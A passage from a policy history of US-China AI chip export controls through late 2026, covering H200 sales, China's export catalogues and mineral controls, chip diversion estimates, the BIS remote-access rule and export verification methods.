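Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's next quarterly forecast excludes data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

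At $25,000 per chip, the H100 price implied by CSIS's figures, sales of $2.4 billion would represent 96,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because H200s are likely to cost more. Still, 96,000 H200s have nearly twice the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland, a NATO ally, to import over three years under its national quota. The United States approved larger sales to China within two years of setting that quota.

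Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is several times the number Nvidia could have sold for $2.4 billion. The estimate may be too high, or the stored chips may include some that Nvidia sold in other quarters or has not yet counted as sold. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

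Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause of the halt, but Kress did not confirm that they were the reason. Nvidia might also have stopped because of American licence conditions or because it had better uses for its supply.

### Keeping customers or adding computing power

The main argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA tools, and moving a program to a Huawei chip takes time. If Chinese companies can buy H200s, their engineers have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses customers who would pay for its chips and help find their faults. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia can also spend the revenue on research, and its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market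 at about $50 billion a year.

IFP argues the opposite, that an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without replacing a Chinese chip, because Huawei can already sell all the chips it can make. It estimates that the AI chips China produces in 2026 would have only 1 to 2 percent of the total computing power of those the United States produces, because Chinese factories can't make enough processors and memory. IFP also expected the Chinese government to protect its chipmakers' sales whatever the US government did.

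IFP estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between about 1.2 and 6.7. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on whether developers can use the newest chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic. For training at 8 bits, the H200 offers about 70 percent as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so a Chinese company could build a cluster as powerful as one made of B300s for about 50 percent more.

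The disagreement is mostly about what limits Chinese chipmakers. If the limit is factory capacity, American chip sales give China more computing power now and do little to hold Huawei back. The sales could slow Huawei's progress if Chinese chipmakers mainly lack customers and good software. IFP has the better evidence for the short term. The software argument depends on habits that take years to form, and the sales have been too small and too recent to test it.

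Beijing's own import restrictions complicate both arguments. When IFP made its estimates, Beijing had not restricted chips as advanced as the H200, and IFP expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of them. Within weeks, Covington notes, Beijing had reportedly told several companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. This kept China's gain in computing power far below IFP's estimates for unlimited sales. The restrictions also weaken the software argument, since Beijing can let companies buy enough chips for urgent needs and still keep most demand for Huawei. But they suggest that Chinese officials, too, think American imports could hold back their own chipmakers.

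### When the state takes a share

Charging for a licence makes most sense if officials think the risk is real but small enough to accept in return for money or some other concession. A 25 percent payment by the buyer or seller does not reduce any help an H200 would give China's military, and if the chip is safe to sell, there is no national security reason to restrict it.

The charge might reduce the risk a little by making chips more expensive. If Chinese buyers paid all of it, and chips were the whole cost of a cluster, the 50 percent cost disadvantage that IFP estimates for training would rise to about 88 percent. China would lose less if Nvidia absorbed some of the charge or Beijing subsidised the buyers.

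The tariff also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, since each chip sold to China adds to its revenue. That revenue has been too small to matter much to the federal budget. Even if the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales, it would have raised only $600 million. The precedent may matter more, because Chinese negotiators saw a control reversed during trade talks in 2025 and can reasonably ask for other controls to be included in the next deal.

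Some members of Congress want to limit this discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require officials to send Congress a certification 30 days before BIS licenses advanced AI chips for China. Allies may also object. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China for common security, which is harder to do while it collects a quarter of the value of the chips it lets Nvidia sell there.

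## 2020 to 2026: China's own export lists and purchase limits

Like the United States, China leaves most trade open and requires permission for selected items, but it selects them differently. American controls on China mainly cover the newest chips and chipmaking machines. China restricts exports of some of its newest know-how, and also of minerals that firms have refined by much the same methods for decades. Since 2023 it has also limited purchases of American chips.

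### Two export lists

The first Chinese list comes under the Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020 and combined rules from six regulations. The law covers dual-use items, military and nuclear goods, and anything else related to national security. Exporters need a licence for every item on the control list. Officials can also put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows that an unlisted item could endanger national security. Officials consider the item's sensitivity, destination, buyer and use when they decide on an application, much as BIS does. The law also allows China to take reciprocal measures against countries that "abuse" their own export controls.

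The second list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, is older and less well known. The commerce and science ministries have kept it since 2001, and it covers know-how such as manufacturing processes and designs. An account on Personal Learnings describes the first list as Beijing's tool for retaliation over minerals, and the second as a way to manage civilian technology that matters to China's industrial competitiveness, including crop breeding.

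The catalogue comes closer to naming the layers than anything in American law does. Firms may not export prohibited technologies. To export a restricted one, they need preliminary approval before they negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer, and then a licence once they have a contract. They may freely export any technology in neither group.

In August 2020 the ministries added algorithms that recommend content to individual users, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. In July 2025 they added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation, that addition is a sign that China is confident it leads the world in the field. A country has little to protect when foreigners already have better technology, so the catalogue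 also roughly shows where Chinese officials think China is ahead.

### From gallium to rare earths

China announced on 3 July 2023 that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, three days after the Dutch government published its limits on exports of lithography machines. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast chargers, and germanium in night-vision lenses and optical fibre. The rule applied to every destination and took effect on 1 August. China's customs data showed no exports of either metal that month.

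| Announced | What China restricted | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, by a ban in principle | Suspended in November 2025, for a term ending 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, with their alloys and magnets, by licence | Left in force by the 2025 truce |
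| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, rare-earth know-how and equipment, some battery materials, and certain goods made abroad | Suspended in November 2025, for a term ending 10 November 2026 |

The December 2024 ban came one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. China introduced rare-earth licence requirements on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country.

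Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of the seven on the April list, dysprosium and terbium, keep strong magnets from weakening in heat, so they are important for electric cars, drones and missiles. The licence rule set no quota, but officials took weeks to process applications. In May, China's magnet exports were about 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets.

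On 9 October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over sales between foreign countries. Under the new rule, a foreign firm would need a Chinese licence to export certain listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. The rule also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, regardless of how much Chinese material they contained.

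Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that people called this China's version of the foreign direct product rule. It traces the legal basis to Article 49 of export regulations that China had issued a year earlier. It reports that ASML was lobbying Dutch and American officials because the company would need Beijing's approval to re-export products containing Chinese rare earths.

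The October rules also borrowed the American way of sorting buyers, including a line at advanced chips, to decide who could buy metals. Officials would normally refuse foreign military users, and would decide case by case if the materials were for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or AI with potential military uses.

In *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui starts the sequence with BIS's 50 percent ownership rule of 29 September 2025. China announced its own measures ten days later. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but Chinese officials had probably drafted the measures earlier and were waiting for an occasion to announce them, because ten days is very little time to write several technical rules.

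After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each side suspended its rule for a year. Washington has since extended its suspension. China's one-year term ended in November 2026, so the 0.1 percent test now binds foreign firms unless Beijing has also extended its suspension. The truce did not remove the April 2025 licence requirements, which China can use to slow deliveries again without writing a new rule.

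### Why a cheap material can be strategic

Gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The world produces several hundred tonnes of new gallium a year, nearly all of it in China. A year's supply is worth a few hundred million dollars, but the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American output by $3.4 billion.

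The price of a material reflects what it costs to get a little more when supplies are normal. A government threatening to cut off the material is interested in the value of the production that would stop. That loss can be large, even if the technology is old, when one country dominates supply, buyers hold small stocks and substitutes take years to develop. Old, cheap technology can even strengthen the threat, because low prices drive out competitors. Germany stopped producing new gallium in 2016, when it could not compete with Chinese producers.

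Total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, indicates what a rival could do with a product. China's mineral controls are based on what buyers can't do without the product, which a computing-speed threshold doesn't measure. Jake Sullivan's term "chokepoints" included this kind of dependence. ASML's lithography machines are strategic on both grounds, and gallium is strategic mainly because buyers depend on it.

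This kind of power weakens as a government uses it. After the April 2025 controls, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for part of its output. No private investor would have offered that while Chinese metal was cheap and reliable. American chip controls give Chinese buyers a similar reason to pay for Huawei's development. Other countries can copy rare-earth separation and refining more easily than extreme ultraviolet lithography, but new plants take years to build, so China's advantage is likely to last through several more rounds of negotiation.

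### Nexperia and the shortage of simple chips

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic components such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Cars contain hundreds of them, in parts from brakes to window motors. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned Nexperia since 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS published its ownership rule, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant for emergencies. The order let the economy minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The minister said the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity and know-how out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

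The Dutch government denied acting at Washington's request. But court documents showed that American officials had told the government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from US restrictions. The government may have had its own reasons, as it said, while also knowing what Washington wanted.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing. The ban could therefore stop chips made from German wafers from reaching German carmakers. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages.

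One missing 10-cent chip can hold up a $40,000 car. Carmakers could find similar components elsewhere, but they had to test and approve each replacement before using it in a brake or an airbag, a process that can take months.

China began to exempt civilian shipments in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The company remained split between its Dutch head office, which had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese business, which declared that it would run itself. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

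Nexperia's products would fall in the general layer under any performance test in this history, and packaging them is not advanced work. Still, within a week two governments treated the company as a national security matter, one because of who controlled it and the other because of where it packaged its chips. General technology therefore becomes strategic when its supply is no longer secure. Such technology is hard to protect in advance, because officials can list the few machines able to print 5-nanometre chips but can't easily list every cheap part whose absence would stop a factory.

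The case also weakens the argument that trade in ordinary goods preserves peace while governments restrict advanced ones. Carmakers' dependence on the chips gave China a quick way to respond to a Dutch decision about a company. It also gave both sides a reason to settle, and shipments began to resume within about five weeks.

### Limits on buying American chips

Chinese officials have published some of their limits on foreign chips and communicated others privately. The private limits are known only from press reports, which usually rely on unnamed people at the companies concerned.

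| Date | Limit or action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying from the American memory maker Micron | Published decision |
| July 2025 | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | Published notice |
| August 2025 | Officials discourage firms from using the H20, especially for government work | Press reports |
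| September 2025 | The regulator tells large internet firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Customs officers step up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports | Press reports |
| November 2025 | New data centres with state money must use Chinese AI chips | Press reports |
| January 2026 | Goods made in China get a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing | Published rule |
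| January 2026 | Customs officials tell agents that the H200 may not enter | Press reports |

The purchasing rule lowers the price of a domestic bid by 20 percent when officials compare it with an imported one. If a Chinese-made server costs 1.2 million yuan and an imported one costs 1 million, officials treat the Chinese server as costing 960,000 yuan and choose it. A domestic product can therefore cost up to 25 percent more and still match an import. The rule covers only government purchases, so it doesn't apply to Alibaba or ByteDance when they buy for their own use.

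The unpublished instructions matter more for those firms. In July 2025 the regulator said it was concerned about tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had these "backdoors". The concern had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring exporters to build location checks into advanced chips, but the regulator published no evidence of a flaw.

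Protection for Chinese chipmakers explains the pattern better. Beijing tightened its instructions as Washington loosened its rules, and the instructions covered the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, which Huawei had some chance of replacing. Beijing reportedly allowed purchases of the stronger H200 in special cases. This lets officials ease the worst shortages while reserving most future demand for domestic suppliers.

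Private instructions are easy to reverse, and foreign companies have difficulty challenging them. They also make it hard for outsiders to tell a ban from a delay or a rumour. The US government had used a similar method to restrict the H20 in April 2025.

### The draft of October 2026

Chinese officials spent the first half of 2026 preparing controls on AI technology. In July, the risk consultancy RANE (2026) summarised a Reuters report that officials had met AI companies to discuss limiting exports of advanced models, possibly including models with openly published weights.

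The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published the draft on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would list 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The Chinese magazine writer Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the main AI tests:

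- **Models:** Exports of a model trained on China's "core data" would be prohibited. A model trained on "important data" would be restricted at any size. So would the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable.
- **Agents:** One test for a restricted system of AI agents is whether at least 60 can work together, finish within twice the time one agent takes and agree at least 85 percent of the time. Agent technology that meets the performance tests would move up to the prohibited group if its main use is in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.
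- **Chips:** Restrictions would cover design know-how for advanced chips, including those made at 14 nanometres or below. Finished chips would stay outside them.
- **Computing clusters:** A firm would need a licence to sell the complete plans for a data centre with 10,000 or more AI chips, or the source code that manages one.

The figure of 10^26 operations also appeared in the American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. The top-ten test has no American equivalent. Its threshold would rise as models improve, so officials would not have to keep raising it as they did the old computer limits. But a developer can't calculate its rank from a data sheet, and a model may be in the top ten on one benchmark and well outside it on another. A model could also leave the restricted group because a competitor released a better one.

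### Products out, know-how in

China's commerce ministry said in a question-and-answer statement that foreigners could keep using even restricted Chinese AI models through websites, apps, online software and programming interfaces (APIs). They could also run small versions on their own devices. Installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre would count as an export. A Chinese developer that installed the model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

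This line follows the Bucy report's distinction between selling a product and teaching someone to make it. A foreign company that sends questions to a model gets answers, while one that receives the weights can study the model, alter it and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier.

The controls exempt technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Releasing a restricted technology openly would still count as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as a firm applies. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten. The rules would hardly affect it because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify for the public-domain exemption because it is closed.

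With the exemption, the controls do little to keep Chinese AI from rivals, since anyone can download many of the best models. The exemption makes more sense if officials mainly want advance notice of what firms plan to release. An automatic licence gives them that notice, and they could later stop granting it automatically.

Since 2022, Chinese firms have needed an American licence to send some advanced chip designs to a factory such as TSMC's. Under the draft, they would need a Chinese licence too, though the ministry says this licence would also be automatic.

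### Registration and the Manus case

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, firms must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including under deals already in progress. The requirement applies when a firm sells a technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The firm must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, and judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

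Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to release or license technology abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Two quick successes for prominent firms are weak evidence of how officials will treat a smaller company or a sale to an American buyer.

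The ownership trigger probably stems partly from the case of Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. According to Rong, Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that screens foreign investment prohibited the deal. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was operating independently again. Neither the US nor the Chinese government accepted that the move to Singapore resolved its concerns. Washington, which had examined an earlier American investment in Manus, worried that American money was helping a Chinese company, while Beijing worried that an American company was acquiring Chinese know-how.

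China also brought in new rules on outbound investment on 1 July 2026. According to Rong, those rules govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the catalogue identifies the technology that matters.

### Beijing's reasons and its critics

The ministry gave safety as its first reason. Its main example was AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which criminals could use against power grids or government systems. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

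Safety is a convincing reason to restrict malicious code but a poor one to restrict large polysilicon plants, which the draft also covers. The ministry cites the growing use of solar cells in spacecraft and defence. An unnamed solar executive gave a simpler explanation in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), describing a strategy of "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones". In the same state newspaper, Cui defended the catalogue as a way to keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's newest technology. Both remarks are about keeping a commercial lead. American officials have also mixed security and commercial motives since at least the dispute with Japan in the 1980s.

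The draft's technical tests name no country, but the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Licensing officials will also know each export's destination. Yuyuan Tantian's contrast between China's approach and American rules that sort countries into groups is therefore only partly fair.

Foreign critics have focused on the truce and on how broad the registration duty is. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that Washington might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said registration could affect investments, patent deals and company sales, especially in drug development. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned that an export control is usually not a ban. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks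 tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) similarly says the exemptions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of what they transfer.

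## 2026: Diversion, rented computing and the control of AI models

Limits on chip exports can fail if chips are diverted to barred users, or if barred companies rent the chips over a network while they stay where the exporter delivered them. In 2026 the United States tried to close both routes. For 18 days in June it also required licences for access to two finished AI models.

### Estimates of diverted chips

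Nobody publishes figures on chip smuggling, so researchers work from court cases, news investigations and trade statistics. The documented cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

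Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Diverted chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of that range and well over half at the high end.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, provides a separate check by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

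The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a larger figure in December 2026, writing in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The number of chips depends on how much power each one draws. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computing for the same power, so the total could be well above 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

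The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from the firm's own data, which outsiders can't check. The firm's public evidence is again trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's statistics. The gap shows that servers reach China by indirect routes, which is legal for ordinary servers.

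The server prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. They estimate the value of suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone.

Researchers who trace individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The Wire China describes a larger criminal case, in which a ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, many of them H200s. The Justice Department announced the case on the same day President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s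 to China.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Even if this is true of Nvidia's sales, it could be misleading about China, because Nvidia sells so many chips worldwide that a small share of them would add a lot to what Chinese companies have.

### The Megaspeed investigation

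Megaspeed is a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that other reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, the lower figure would buy about 92,000 chips.

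As of November 2026, US officials suspected that some of the chips had been smuggled to China, but the allegation was unproven. The Commerce Department investigated first, and the Justice Department later took over.

American export rules, by contrast, generally allowed the rental business. An investigator who found all of Megaspeed's servers in Southeast Asia could rule out smuggling, but Chinese companies would still have had access to them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

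### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to a company that supplies computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data and gets results back, while the chip never moves. This was a sensible way to treat online services in 2009, but it left a large gap once computing itself became scarce.

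The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote use directly. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power today. In November 2026, BIS avoided the problem by attaching the licence to the chips instead of the rental.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

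The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

It mainly requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of them. BIS reviews applications case by case.

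Only 214 of Nvidia's faster B300s would reach the same limit. Running at a sustained 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s could do the arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. They would need more than ten years to train a model that took 10^26 operations. The limit therefore allows modest training projects but rules out the largest ones.

BIS counts the chips at "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. For example, a Malaysian operator might rent a Chinese company 500 H200s at one site and 400 at another. Each site is below the limit, but their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP is above it, so the operator's suppliers need a licence if the sites are linked.

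The limit depends on what a data centre supplies, so it is less restrictive for a customer that rents from several unconnected operators. Such a customer would have trouble combining the chips for one training run, but could still use them to run finished models, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but this limit is much better suited to restricting training.

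The rule also covers changes in use after delivery. For example, an operator might buy chips to serve local banks and later lease them to a company in Beijing. US export law can treat a new use within the same foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence even though the chips had not moved.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would affect their future chip supplies, since BIS can't easily take back the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators could point out that BIS had told the industry for 17 years that renting was not an export.

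Commercial recommender systems are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks they pose less of a threat. But the same chips can be switched to training a language model within a day, so the exemption works only if the operator can see what its customers are doing and reports a change.

### Five countries and their American data centres

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not a Chinese customer would use the chips. BIS exempted shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The limit on renting to Chinese firms applies to both companies.

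The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

The rule apparently had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. If these reports are right, the rule has also delayed projects that had nothing to do with China.

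John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes". Supporters can also argue that the rule leaves most countries alone, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which it formally repealed.

Cloud companies can object that the rule took effect before they could comment, which they have until 19 January 2027 to do. The Semiconductor Industry Association made the same complaint about the Diffusion Rule in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), criticising officials for acting "without formal industry consultation" and calling the rule "poorly calibrated". Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues this time. If a cloud company moves work between several small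 data centres to save electricity, they may be counted as one large one.

The five governments can object, as the EU did in 2025, that Washington is treating a whole country as a security risk because of what some companies do there. The American exemption strengthens their case because it favours US cloud firms over local ones. The exemption is defensible on security grounds, since US authorities can enforce rules more easily against an American parent company than a foreign one. But officials cannot tell from American ownership alone who is renting the computing power.

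In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which is a gap in the controls.

### Chips made to someone else's design

A contract chipmaker, or foundry, makes chips from its customers' designs. It knows the size of each die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, but may not know how fast the finished product will be or who will eventually buy it.

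In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier. TSMC had apparently made the die for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had more than two million such dies. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stock would last up to nine more months, after which Huawei would have to rely on dies from Chinese factories.

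The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below belongs in 3A090.a, the strictest class, and is meant for data centres, so a customer can no longer get an AI chip made just by describing it as something else.

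A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on BIS's list of approved companies or has a temporary authorisation. It can also do so if it or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). A factory can estimate the count from the die's area and manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to trust the designer's data sheet. The count is weak evidence of what a chip is for, but a chip with few transistors can't be very powerful.

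The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers without approved or authorised status, if they or their parent companies are in a place where AI chips need a licence. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. That licence requirement now covers the five added countries, so the change may also affect ordinary chip designers in Singapore or Malaysia, whose phone or network chips could face the presumption with fewer ways to rebut it.

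### What inspectors can check

All these rules rely on someone finding out where chips are and who uses them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) used their own judgement to rate the effectiveness of ten methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

| What the method checks | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | On-site inspection; random requests to return a chip; response-time checks | Remote video inspection; video tours directed by an auditor | Shipping and sales documents |
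| Who the customer is | None | Stronger customer checks; audits of those checks | None |
| How the customer uses them | None | Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business |

A response-time check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply:

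maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since busy networks also cause delays. The method works only if the chip can prove its identity, and it can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

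Visits to data centres are harder to automate and can still miss diverted servers. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, alleging that they used non-working copies of servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment runs.

Enforcement is weakest after a resale. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert the chips. BIS says that a seller must ask questions when there are warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. US rules also bind foreign resellers, but American officials may need another government's help to see their records or arrest their staff.

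BIS has few staff for this work and outdated technology. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. They would rather have private auditors do much of the checking, under a government accreditation system that does not yet exist. Auditors paid by exporters would have a reason to keep their clients happy, so BIS would have to check the auditors too.

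The methods with a high rating all establish where a chip is, which doesn't help with renting, because a rented chip is where it is supposed to be. To enforce the limit of 12 million TPP, officials need to know who is behind each cloud account and how much computing it receives, and the methods for this have medium or low ratings. BIS has therefore extended its rules to the kind of use it is least able to verify. The limit may still work well against large, established cloud companies, which keep detailed bills and would lose a lot from a ban on new chips.

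### Licences for Mythos and Fable

Chip controls affect which models a rival can train or run. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted the use of finished models. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

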